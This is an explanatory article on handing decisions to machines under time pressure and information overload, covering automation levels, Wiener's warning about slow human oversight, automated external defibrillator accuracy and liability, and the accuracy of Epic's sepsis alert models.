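# Delegating decisions to machines under time pressure and information overload

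## Why people hand decisions to machines when time or attention runs out

Delegating a decision to a machine means letting the machine's output settle it, either by design or because nobody has time to check. People do this when they have too little time for a single decision or too many decisions to make. In *Adaptive Automation*, Inagaki (2003) gives a pilot whose engine fails during the take-off run one or two seconds to recognise the alert, work out what has happened, decide whether to stop, and pull back the throttles. An office with ten clerks and several thousand applications has time to consider any one application, but not nearly enough to consider them all.

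### What counts as delegation

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for AI agents that pass tasks to one another and to people, defines delegation broadly, to include the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability along with the task. A narrower definition that leaves out these transfers suits hurried decisions better, because a machine often ends up with authority that nobody chose to give it. Whether responsibility also passes to the machine is disputed, and some philosophers argue that there can be a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is responsible.

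*Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support in organisations, uses a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole. Formal authority is the official right to decide, while real authority belongs to whoever controls the information and the initiative. A manager who signs whatever option a system ranks first keeps formal authority but has little real authority. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), on supply chains, similarly separates the decisions an AI agent is permitted to make from how independently it makes them in practice.

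Engineers usually describe how work is divided between people and computers with a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised in 1978. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer acts without human input. The levels in between can be grouped fairly well into four forms of delegation, and Inagaki gives examples of them from aircraft and warships.

| Form | Levels | Example |
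|---|---|---|
| The machine advises | 2–4 | A collision-avoidance system tells pilots to climb. They should begin within five seconds, but may disregard the advice if they are sure it is wrong. |
| The machine acts once a person approves | 5 | In one mode of the Aegis naval combat system the computer prepares the weapon and an operator presses the fire button. |
| The machine acts unless a person objects | 6 | A combat aircraft warns its pilot to pull up, then takes control if the pilot does not respond. |
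| The machine acts alone | 7–10 | In its fully automated mode Aegis defends the ship without the operator, because the operator may be too slow. |

Dowding and Taylor (2024), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust*, use coarser categories, placing humans "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. "In the loop" covers both advice and approval, "on the loop" means that a person can override the machine, and "out of the loop" means that nobody can override it case by case. For a person short of time, the important detail is what happens if they do nothing. If an overworked clerk never reaches a file, it is blocked when the machine needs approval but goes through when the machine can proceed unless someone objects.

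### Four stages of a task

Rating a whole system at a single level of automation leaves out differences between its parts. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide a task into four stages that designers can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Radar automates the first stage, and a control-room screen that projects the future pressure in a reactor automates the second. The collision-avoidance system in the table automates the third by choosing a manoeuvre, but it cannot fly the manoeuvre, so the pilots must.

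A US National Research Council committee used this scheme to consider future air traffic control. According to Sheridan, whom Inagaki quotes, the members agreed after much debate that machines could and should do most of the information gathering and analysis, but that human controllers should continue to make the decisions, apart from certain decision aids then under development.

The early stages of a decision constrain the later ones. If an engine catches fire late in the take-off run, some aircraft delay the fire bell until the plane has reached a height of, say, 400 feet, or until perhaps 25 seconds have passed. The designers had good reason, since a loud alarm at that moment could provoke a worse mistake than the fire, but they have also decided in advance what the crew will be thinking about. *Behavioural feasible set* makes the same point about office software, arguing that a system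 that selects the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even where managers make every final choice.

### When speed favours the machine

For decisions that cannot wait, a simple comparison captures most of the argument. The machine does better than the person when

a × V(s) > b × V(t)

Here *a* is the machine's accuracy, meaning the probability that it picks the right action, and *b* is the person's. The machine acts at time *s* and the person at time *t*, both counted from the moment a decision becomes possible. The right action has value V(s) if taken at time *s* and V(t) if taken at time *t*.

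Suppose a machine is right 80% of the time and acts at once, when the right action is worth 100 and a wrong one is worth nothing. A person is right 95% of the time but takes two minutes, by which point the right action is worth only 70. On average, the machine's decisions are worth 80 and the person's 66.5, so the machine is the better choice even though it is less accurate. If the delay had reduced the value by only a tenth, the person would have been the better choice, averaging 85.5 to the machine's 80.

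The comparison is a cut-down form of expected utility, the standard measure of how good an action is under uncertainty. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (2013), which deals with monitoring the Space Shuttle's propulsion systems, has the fuller version:

EU(A, t) = Σ p(H) × u(A, H, t)

The short formula multiplies the probability of each state *H* that the system might be in, p(H), by the value *u* of taking action *A* at time *t* if the system is in that state, then adds up the results (the Σ). It leaves out the harm that a wrong action does, and including that harm can reverse the answer. In the example, if every wrong action does an amount of harm *C*, the machine scores 80 − 0.2C and the person 66.5 − 0.05C, so the slow, careful person is the better choice once *C* exceeds 90. Anyone who argues for a machine on speed alone is assuming that mistakes do little harm.

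The shape of *V* also matters. *Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) distinguishes urgency, where the loss grows steadily with delay, from a deadline, where delay does little or no harm until a certain point and then a great deal. The decision window is the time between when a decision becomes possible and when it comes too late to help. Under a pure deadline, a machine that answers in a millisecond has no advantage over a person who answers within the window, but under urgency, every second the person takes adds to the loss.

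A less obvious drawback of waiting for better evidence is that it can raise how certain a person needs to be before acting. *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (2013) analyzes a choice between two actions, one of which is worth taking only if a particular condition is present. That action is the better choice when the probability of the condition is above a threshold, and the threshold rises as delay reduces the action's benefit.

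Inagaki applied this kind of reasoning to the failed engine. Below the "take-off decision speed", V1, pilots should stop, and above it they should take off and make an emergency landing. Inagaki's model allowed for false alerts, for pilots who misread the situation or hesitate, and for the harm done by wrong or late decisions. On those assumptions, Inagaki proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide. The pilot should decide while the aircraft is well below V1, and the computer should decide when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate. In between, who should decide depends on the situation.

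If an engine fails during takeoff, pilots should stop before the decision speed, V1, and continue after it. Cockpits show "Engine failure", and pilots sometimes make the wrong choice. Inagaki proposed showing "Go" or "Abort" instead. In experiments with Takae and Moray, the improved display alone did not make decisions as accurate as trading authority between pilot and computer did.

### Wiener's objection to the off switch

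One compromise is to let the fast machine act while a person stands by to stop it. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that human control of a machine can fail because people act too slowly. By the time a driver sees the danger and reacts, the car may already have hit the wall.

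People supervising a fast machine may react too slowly, and they may also not realize that they need to act. Wiener compared the human supervisor to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand because they can no longer sense their body's position. Even with a working off switch, if the machine handles its incoming data faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off."

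A supervisor can intervene too late even when the machine is no cleverer than the supervisor. The learning machines Wiener discussed played checkers, and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. The delay can also last months rather than seconds. In another of Wiener's examples, a factory programmed for maximum output keeps making bottles until its owner is bankrupt, having found out six months late that production should have stopped.

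Wiener concluded that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt in time had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really want. This condition is demanding, and it means that people exercise most of their control before the machine starts. It also weakens the case for systems that act unless somebody objects, because a right to object is worth very little to a person who cannot notice a fault and respond in time.

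### When there are too many cases

For a large pile of cases the arithmetic is different:

m = (r × T) / n

In this formula, *m* is the minutes available per case, *r* the number of reviewers, *T* the minutes each reviewer has, and *n* the number of cases. Ten reviewers with 420 working minutes each and 2,100 cases have two minutes per case. If a proper examination takes 12 minutes, their review capacity (the number of cases they can examine properly in the time available) is 350, and the other 1,750 cases will get at most a glance.

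The office can hire people, extend the deadline, take fewer cases or bring in a machine. Having a machine recommend a decision and a person sign it does not by itself give the reviewer more than two minutes per case. Unless the machine's work makes a proper examination short enough to fit in that time, the reviewer will sign without having properly examined the case.

Dowding and Taylor argue that delegating to an algorithm saves effort only if the user doesn't watch everything it does. They borrow two terms from economics, treating the user as a principal, who hands over a task, and the algorithm as an agent, which performs it. Someone who could monitor a car mechanic perfectly might as well repair the car. Rouse, whom Inagaki quotes, similarly observed that people have the least attention to spare for an aid when they need it most, and that a person with the resources to instruct and monitor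 it could probably do the task with little or no help.

The formula also treats a minute of human attention as valuable in itself, which it may not be. Dowding and Taylor cite Hekler and colleagues, who found that dermatologists and a neural network together classified images of suspected skin cancer more accurately than either did alone. But they also cite Kleinberg and Verschuere, who found that letting people overrule a machine that detects deceptive statements made the judgements less accurate. Some decisions also matter so little that they don't merit human attention, even where it would improve them.

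### Information overload

People can also struggle to decide when they have too much material about a single case. Information overload occurs when a person receives more information than they can use, so that further information makes their decisions worse. The relationship is usually described as an inverted U, in which decisions improve with the first facts, peak, and then get worse as the reader loses track.

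The evidence for this curve is mixed. Buchanan and Kock review the main experiments in *Information Overload and Worker Performance*. Jacoby and colleagues found the inverted U in a 1974 study of how shoppers choose between brands, and Malhotra and others challenged the finding. In 1992 Hahn, Lawson and Young offered a way to reconcile the results. As information increased, decision quality rose and then fell when their subjects were under time pressure, but kept rising when they were not.

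Hahn's result would support explaining delegation by time pressure, but other results fit that explanation less well. Iselin found that more diverse information made people take longer to decide in a simulated business task but did not reduce their profit, which agrees with Hahn's result if they had time to spare. However, Meyer and colleagues studied groups and found that the amount of information affected the quality of decisions, while time pressure did not.

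Most of these studies took place in laboratories, on problems whose outcome did not matter to the subjects. Buchanan and Kock instead surveyed 108 MBA students, nearly all of whom had professional jobs. About two-thirds said that they usually experienced information overload, and those who felt it more strongly also tended to report more damage to their work. However, the survey covered only perceptions and did not measure anyone's decisions. A cautious conclusion is that extra information can hurt, most plausibly when the reader is in a hurry, and that nobody has found a general point at which it starts to.

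Overload is one reason managers turn to AI, according to *Only a Coward hides behind AI* (Freisinger and Schneider, 2021). In the paper's experiments on layoffs, people in the decision-maker's position were less willing to delegate the choice to AI when they were deciding for others. However, the people the decision would affect did not generally prefer a human.

### Alerts and the errors they invite

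People who are short of time or attention often use a machine that checks every case and alerts them to the few that need a person. The machine's sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged. The staff who receive the alerts care more about the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, which can be very low even when sensitivity and specificity are high.

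Suppose a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity screens 10,000 cases, of which 100 are real. It catches 90 of the real cases but also raises false alerts for 990 of the other 9,900. Only 90 of its 1,080 alerts are correct, a positive predictive value of about 8%. If 1,000 of the cases had been real, the same system would have reached 50%. A positive predictive value measured at a hospital or bank where the problem is common is therefore a poor guide to the value at one where it is rare. At 12 minutes per alert, the ten reviewers from the earlier example would need just over three days to clear the 1,080 alerts, and they would spend most of that time on false ones.

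When most warnings turn out to be false, people respond to them less, which is called alert fatigue. Automation bias is the opposite failing, a tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it enough, including when it is wrong. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, class over-reliance as "misuse" of automation and link it to monitoring failures and biased decisions. How much time pressure worsens over-reliance is a question for experiments.

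Both are reasonable ways to save time on an ordinary day, even if they look like laziness. Someone who dismisses every alert from the system above will be right eleven times out of twelve, but will miss all 90 real cases it caught.

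## Defibrillators that decide whether to shock

An automated external defibrillator (AED) is a portable machine that records the heart rhythm of someone who has collapsed and works out whether an electric shock could help. If so, it delivers the shock or tells a bystander to. Shopping centres, airports and fire crews keep AEDs for use before an ambulance arrives. Most bystanders cannot read a heart trace, so AEDs are designed to make the decision for them within the few minutes available.

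### What each minute costs

In cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping blood. *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal* (Lim, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) cites an American Heart Association (AHA) figure of more than 356,000 arrests a year outside US hospitals, about 90% of them fatal. One treatable cause is ventricular fibrillation (VF), in which the heart's lower chambers quiver instead of contracting together. A strong electric shock can stop the quivering and allow an organised rhythm to return. It can also stop ventricular tachycardia (VT), a very fast rhythm that starts in the same chambers. A shock does not help a patient in asystole, where the heart's electrical trace is almost flat. That patient needs cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the chest compressions and breaths that keep some blood moving.

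Irreversible brain injury accelerates after about four minutes without CPR, as Pagnoni, Bolognesi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. Ventricular fibrillation also tends to decay into asystole, so a shock that could have saved a patient may no longer work a few minutes later. Pagnoni and colleagues review a study of Las Vegas casinos in which 74% of patients survived if the first shock came within three minutes of a witnessed collapse, and 49% if it came later.

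Estimates of how much survival falls per minute depend mostly on whether anyone is giving CPR. Lim and colleagues cite studies in which the chance of survival fell by 10–12% a minute without CPR and by 3–4% with continuous CPR. Stieglis, Verkaik and colleagues (2024), in *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination*, followed 3,723 Dutch patients with a witnessed arrest who were in VF when help came. Each extra minute before the shock was associated with a 6% relative drop in the chance of leaving hospital alive. The shock stopped VF in 93% of patients who got it within six minutes of the emergency call and 75% of those who waited more than 16. The study was observational, so patients whom rescuers reached quickly may have differed in other ways, although the researchers adjusted for age, sex, CPR and location.

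### From the pads to the shock

The user sticks two pads to the patient's chest. The pads pick up the electrocardiogram (ECG), the trace of the heart's electrical activity, and later carry the shock. While the machine records, nobody should touch the patient, because movement disturbs the trace.

Software then cleans the recording. In *Reliability of old and new ventricular fibrillation detection algorithms*, Amann, Tratnig and Unterkofler (2005) filtered out slow drift below 1 Hz (one cycle per second) and muscle noise above 30 Hz. The software runs one or more tests on the cleaned trace. One test draws a line at 20% of the highest value in each second and measures the average time between crossings. An average of 400 milliseconds or more counts as a normal rhythm, and a shorter average needs a further test to tell VT from VF. Another test uses frequency, because most normal rhythms spread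 their energy up to about 25 Hz, while VF concentrates it between 3 and 10 Hz.

Every such test has a cut-off, and moving it reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Amann and colleagues tested ten VF detectors, each on about 330,000 stretches of ECG, without picking out the clean ones. Their best detector caught 79% of VF when set to misclassify 5% of other rhythms as VF, but only 66% when set to misclassify 1%. Commercial devices do much better in the field, but the field studies are an easier test because they leave out traces that doctors could not agree on.

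The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example in its file on the *Lifeline/ReviveR DDU-100*, defines a fully automated AED as one that delivers the shock itself and a semi-automated AED as one that advises the user to deliver it. A semi-automated AED therefore needs a person's approval to shock, but this is a weak safeguard because a bystander who cannot read an ECG has no grounds for refusing. The bystander can usefully check that nobody is touching the patient.

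The Jewel, a wearable defibrillator, acts unless the wearer intervenes. According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* for the device, it sounds an alarm, continues its analysis, waits another eight seconds to let the wearer delay the shock, and then delivers it. The wearer's failure to respond is evidence that a shock is needed, because someone in ventricular fibrillation soon loses consciousness.

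### Accuracy goals and results in the field

In 1997 an AHA task force set accuracy goals for each rhythm, to apply to traces free of interference. The table compares these goals with two sets of results from the Paris Fire Brigade. The adult results come from Didon, Jekova and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system with integrated Analyze Whilst Compressing*, and the children's from Menant, Lavignasse and colleagues (2025), in *Automated external defibrillator*.

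| Rhythm | Right answer | AHA goal | Adults: correct | Children: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VF | Shock | Over 90% | 657 of 692 (94.9%) | 71 of 73 (97%) |
| Rapid VT | Shock | Over 75% | Only 3 cases | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| Normal rhythm | No shock | Over 99% | 16 of 16 | 114 of 114 |
| Asystole | No shock | Over 95% | 617 of 619 (99.7%) | 985 of 985 |
| Other organised rhythms | No shock | Over 95% | 1,077 of 1,085 (99.3%) | 413 of 416 (99%) |

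Makers need only report their devices' results for "fine" ventricular fibrillation (VF), which has a very small wave. The adult device advised a shock in 75% of these cases, and the children's devices did so in three of six.

The goals are stricter about needless shocks than about missed ones, partly because few traces call for a shock. In the children's data, only 85 of the 1,600 traces did. The devices advised 79 shocks, and 76 of them were right, a positive predictive value of 96%. With a specificity of 95%, they would have advised about 76 needless shocks instead of 3, and half of their shock advice would have been wrong. A missed VF is also easier to correct, because the machine normally checks again after two minutes of CPR.

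The adult data come from DEFI 2022, a clinical study in which fire crews used 389 AEDs with a new algorithm. Didon and colleagues checked 3,144 of the machines' decisions on 285 patients against three emergency physicians' readings of the same traces. Overall sensitivity was 94.9%, and specificity was above 99% for every kind of rhythm that did not need a shock. The sensitivity is inflated because the study included patients only if the AED had advised a shock at the first analysis, which excluded anyone whose VF it missed at that point.

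Menant and colleagues used no such filter. They reviewed arrests in children from 2010 to 2018 and found that the algorithm missed nine of the 85 rhythms that needed a shock and wrongly advised a shock for three of the other 1,515. Some misses were borderline, such as a heart rate just under the algorithm's VT threshold of 150 beats a minute. In others, VF was so fast that it resembled muscle noise. The three false alarms came from children with unusually large T-waves (the part of the trace where the heart muscle resets), which led the algorithm to count each beat twice. The nine misses involved seven children. Two survived to leave hospital, four did not, and one has no recorded outcome. Two employees of the maker, Schiller Médical, co-wrote both Paris studies, and one of these employees holds the patents on the adult algorithm.

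In *Automated external defibrillator and operator performance in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, Zijlstra, Bekkers and colleagues (2017) examined 1,114 AED recordings and found that people caused more of the failures than the software did. Sensitivity for clear ventricular fibrillation was 99% and specificity was 98%. Yet 67 of 1,073 analysis periods with a shockable rhythm (6%) ended without a shock. In 59 cases the AED advised a shock, correctly or incorrectly, but none followed. The operator failed to give it in 33 of these, somebody had removed the AED in 17, and the operator pressed the off button in eight. Zijlstra and colleagues attribute 72% of all errors to operators or circumstances, and suggest that fully automatic models might prevent most errors. Their own counts make that look optimistic. An automatic model would deliver the 33 shocks and perhaps the eight, but it would not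 stop people removing the device, and it would probably not prevent most of the 34 wrong analyses that they also blame on operators.

In rare cases, AEDs incorrectly advise a shock. Zijlstra and colleagues found 44 such cases, and only two of the resulting shocks changed the patient's rhythm. *Atrial fibrillation mimicking ventricular fibrillation confuses an automated external defibrillator* (Hulleman, Blom and colleagues, 2018) describes a 47-year-old man who received an unnecessary shock because the software classified small waves from the heart's upper chambers as VF. That model's cut-off for wave height was 0.08 millivolts, lower than in other AEDs. A lower cut-off detects more fine VF but can also cause errors like this one.

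### Reading the heart through chest compressions

Chest compressions interfere with rhythm analysis. At 100 to 120 a minute, they add a wave of 1–3 Hz to the ECG, along with harmonics (further waves at multiples of that frequency) that overlap with the frequencies of VF. A simple filter that removes the compression signal also removes some of the heart's own signal. Most AEDs therefore have the rescuer stop compressions for 8 to 20 seconds, during which the patient gets no blood flow.

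The algorithm in DEFI 2022 first analyses 16 seconds of ECG while compressions continue, and acts on the result only after at least a minute of CPR. If the rhythm looks shockable, the machine prompts the rescuer to stop and takes five seconds to confirm it on a trace free of compression artefact. Otherwise compressions continue for the full two minutes. The early check is useful because VF often comes back after a successful shock, usually within a minute.

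During compressions, the first step caught 92.9% of VF but wrongly flagged 13.5% of asystole. The clean check then rejected all of those false flags, but 76 of the 271 patients who went through the first step had a needless pause, typically of ten seconds. The median time from the return of VF to the next shock fell from 117 seconds to 53, although the comparison was with patients from 2017 and not with a randomised group. A competing system, cprINSIGHT, has a third output for doubtful traces, "pause needed", which it gave in about 30% of analyses.

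Lim and colleagues, two of whom work for the AED maker Defibtech, try to avoid most of these pauses. They trained a neural network to reconstruct the clean ECG from a corrupted one, then passed the result to an existing FDA-approved shock algorithm. The combination detected 97.5% of VF and 94.6% of VT, met the AHA goals for the other rhythms, and left only 3.6% of cases undecided. But they made the test signals by adding 40 real recordings of compressions to clean ECGs, always at the same strength. Real compressions vary, so the DEFI figures, though weaker, are a better guide to performance in an actual rescue.

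### The 2004 trial

An accurate defibrillator helps only if someone gets it to the patient in time. *Public-Access Defibrillation and Survival after Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Hallstrom, Ornato and colleagues, 2004) reports the best test of volunteers and machines working together, the Public Access Defibrillation trial. The researchers randomly assigned 993 "community units", such as shopping malls and apartment complexes, in 24 North American regions. Volunteers in 497 units were trained in CPR alone, and those in the other 496 were trained in CPR and the use of an on-site AED. More than 19,000 volunteers took part between 2000 and 2003.

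The trial compared survivors per unit. Survival rates would have been misleading, because people with an AED to hand might report more arrests. In the units with AEDs, 30 people survived to leave hospital, out of 128 confirmed arrests, compared with 15 out of 107 in the other units. The ratio of survivors per unit was 2.0 (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 3.77), so the true benefit could be anything from slight to very large. The AEDs gave no inappropriate shocks. The average time from the emergency call to the first rhythm check was 6.0 minutes in the AED group and 8.7 minutes in the other.

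The AED units also had more trained volunteers, 23 per unit on average against 18, but this probably explains only a little of the difference, since bystanders gave CPR about equally often in both groups. A more serious limitation is that most cardiac arrests happen at home, and residential buildings had just one survivor in each group.

### A device at minute 3 or a paramedic at minute 8

To apply the speed formula (accuracy times the remaining value of the right action), suppose a patient is in VF. An AED that is right 95% of the time can shock at minute 3, and a paramedic who is right 99% of the time can shock at minute 8. An immediate shock is worth 100, and each minute of delay removes a fixed share of the remaining value. The three rates of loss below are illustrative, but they are within or close to the estimates given earlier.

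| Value lost per minute | AED at minute 3 | Paramedic at minute 8 | AED accuracy needed for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no CPR) | 69 | 43 | 58% |
| 6% (as in the Dutch study) | 79 | 60 | 73% |
| 4% (continuous CPR) | 84 | 71 | 81% |

In the first row, for example, the AED scores 0.95 × 100 × 0.9³, or about 69. It scores much higher than the alternative in every row, and would still score higher with far worse software. The formula slightly understates its advantage, because the paramedic is still on the way and can correct a miss.

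The 99% figure may also overstate paramedics' accuracy. In the pilot study *Paediatric out of hospital cardiac arrest*, Betzer and Lyngby showed 20 rhythms to 14 Danish ambulance staff, who classified 93% correctly in an average of 6.4 seconds. An AED classified all 20 correctly in an average of 6.7 seconds. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that an AED reads an ECG no faster than a trained person does, and that it saves time only because it is already in the building.

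The comparison also has to include the harm of shocking patients who do not need it. High specificity keeps that harm small on average, but wrongful shocks can still happen. *A fatal combination of situs inversus, pregnancy and cardiac arrest* (Calle, De Leeuw and colleagues, 2016) concludes that an AED delivered wrongful shocks, probably because it classified a fast rhythm with very small beats as VF.

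### Why this delegation is widely accepted

The AHA and its European and international counterparts recommend AEDs for both adults and children. The decision is easier to delegate because it is narrow. The machine does not choose whom to treat or when to give up, and cardiologists can usually agree afterwards on the right answer. Their agreement makes it possible to state an error rate for each rhythm and to test new software on recorded traces before it is used on patients. Without an AED, a patient would usually get no shock in the first few minutes, so the machine does not have to outperform a cardiologist to be useful.

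These conditions do not hold equally well everywhere. Six cases are too few to establish an error rate for rapid VT in children, and an ambulance crew that includes someone trained to read ECGs does not have to rely on the machine's advice. Acceptance by professionals has not made AED use universal. Pagnoni and colleagues report that many public AEDs are in buildings that close at night, and that fear and lack of confidence keep bystanders from using the ones they can reach.

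### Who answers for a missed shock

AEDs store the ECG and a log of events, so investigators can often tell whether the software, the hardware or the user caused a missed shock. The law treats these causes differently.

Makers answer to regulators for faulty devices, and early supervision in the United States was fairly light. Between January 2005 and September 2014 the FDA received about 72,000 adverse event reports on AEDs, according to ECRI's *FDA Requires Premarket Approval for Automated External Defibrillators* (2016). Those reports cover every kind of malfunction, so they are weak evidence about the rhythm software. Healio (2015), a medical news site, counted 111 recalls affecting more than two million devices, with poor control of components among the causes. In response to these problems, the FDA (2015) ordered makers to apply for premarket approval, a stricter review than before,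 for AEDs and for essential accessories such as pads and batteries. The change took years. Cardiac Science had sold AEDs in the US since 2003, but its Powerheart models did not receive this approval until December 2018, according to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2018).

Owners have to keep the device working. According to the Alaska Department of Law's *Fiscal Note Analysis* (2015), Alaska gave immunity to people who acquire or provide an AED, but they could still face civil damages arising from, for instance, how they maintained and tested it or whether they told local emergency services where it was. An owner could therefore be liable for a flat battery but not for the device misreading a heart rhythm.

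Bystanders have the most legal protection. In Canada, provincial laws shield people who use an AED to try to save a life, according to the Heart and Stroke Foundation's *Public Access to Automated External Defibrillators (AEDs)*. They are protected because a volunteer who feared a lawsuit might not use the machine, and a patient in ventricular fibrillation would then get no shock until the ambulance came.

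A defibrillator that works as intended can meet the AHA goal and still fail to recognise almost one in ten cases of VF. If a patient dies after such a miss, and the battery was charged and the bystander followed every prompt, there may be nobody to blame for that particular death. However, the people who set the goal and approved the device accepted in advance that some such deaths would occur.

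## Sepsis alerts and triage scores in crowded hospitals

Hospitals use software to monitor thousands of patients and pick out the few who need a doctor soon. Sepsis alerts warn staff that a patient may be having a dangerous reaction to an infection, and triage tools help nurses decide whom to treat first. Both only give advice, but busy staff may not have time to check it, and a patient whom the software wrongly rates as low-risk may wait longer.

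### Why hospitals look for sepsis early

In sepsis, the body's response to a severe infection damages its own organs. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that sepsis caused 11 million deaths in 2017, about a fifth of all deaths worldwide. Guidelines recommend that staff take blood cultures, give broad-spectrum antibiotics and fluids, measure lactate (which rises when tissues are short of oxygen), and use drugs to raise blood pressure if fluids fail. Staff should do all this within hours of recognising sepsis, because studies have linked delay to more deaths.

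Doctors therefore have much longer to decide than in cardiac arrest, and a doctor who looks at the right patient usually still has time to act. Identifying that patient is difficult. Singla, Gupta and colleagues (2026) note in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* that early signs of sepsis are often vague and overlap with those of other illnesses. Emergency departments are also often crowded with other people who need urgent care.

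Sepsis is also harder to define than ventricular fibrillation. Under the current Sepsis-3 criteria, researchers usually count a case when staff took a culture and gave antibiotics, and the patient's organ function worsened by a set amount at around the same time. Whether a patient counts therefore depends partly on what staff did. A patient with sepsis whom nobody treated does not count as a case, so detecting that patient's sepsis does not improve a model's measured accuracy.

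### From a patient's record to an alert

The most studied sepsis model in the United States comes from Epic Systems, a company whose software holds patients' records at many hospitals. Epic released the first version in 2018. It used logistic regression, which multiplies each item in the record by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk between 0 and 1:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

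Each *x* is an item of data, such as a temperature or a laboratory result, and each *b* is a weight that the developers fitted to the records of past patients. The software repeats the calculation every 15 minutes with any new data. If the score passes the hospital's chosen threshold, an alert prompts the staff to consider sepsis.

The second version, from 2022, replaced the single sum with gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Its scores run from 0 to 100 but are not probabilities, so a score of 25 does not mean a 25% chance of sepsis. Hospitals can retrain this version on their own patients' records.

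Researchers usually summarise such a model by its AUC, the "area under the curve". This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The AUC does not depend on the alert threshold or on how common sepsis is, so a model can have a high AUC and still produce mostly false alerts.

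### Epic's first model

Hundreds of US hospitals were using the first version when Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital system (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The model's AUC was 0.63. The table below is based on the published counts for an alert threshold score of 6.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
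|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 843 of 2,552 cases (a sensitivity of 33%) and did not flag 29,775 of the 35,903 other hospitalisations (a specificity of 83%). Only 12% of its 6,971 alerts were correct (its positive predictive value).

The same 12% follows from the sensitivity, the specificity and the sepsis rate *p*, which was 6.6% (about 7%):

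PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Out of 1,000 hospitalisations, 66 involve sepsis, and the model detects a third of them, or 22. It also wrongly flags 17% of the other 934, or 159. Of the resulting 181 alerts, 22 (12%) are correct. Staff who picked patients at random would be right 6.6% of the time, so an alert slightly less than doubles the odds of finding sepsis. For half of the alerts to be correct at the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to be nearly 98%.

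Even a correct alert is useful only if staff have not already acted. The model flagged just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one patient it might have helped for every 38 alerts.

Epic had reported much better results. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the Michigan team did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but objected that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which are imprecise about whether and when a patient developed it. Healthcare IT News's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that a higher threshold would produce fewer false positives and suit doctors and nurses better. That is true, but the model was already missing two-thirds of cases, and a higher threshold would have made it miss more.

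Another problem was that the first version used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the score could rise because the doctor had noticed something. An alert that mostly reflects what the doctor already suspects can look accurate in a study but add little on the ward. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, cites a reported accuracy of 87% that fell to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture.

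### The updated model

The second version is clearly better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, each of which had retrained the new version on its own data. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13–26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7–14% for the old version. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the old one.

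The model's performance varied a lot between sites. To catch 60% of cases, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37, so a hospital that copies another's threshold may get far more or far fewer alerts than it expects. The model did worst at the two specialist academic centres, which had sicker patients and more sepsis that began late in the stay.

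The sensitivity figure also leaves some patients out. The model is unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as misses lowers the model's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

Counting one result per patient also understates the staff's workload, because the model scores patients every 15 minutes and can flag the same patient many times. When Wong and colleagues counted each score separately, staff had to check 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. At five minutes per alert, that would be roughly two to three hours of work per case.

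### Why muting alerts can backfire

Many hospitals mute further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first one. Wong and colleagues recommend this because it greatly reduces the number of alerts, although it did not make the remaining alerts much more accurate. A study from Boston suggests that muting can do harm.

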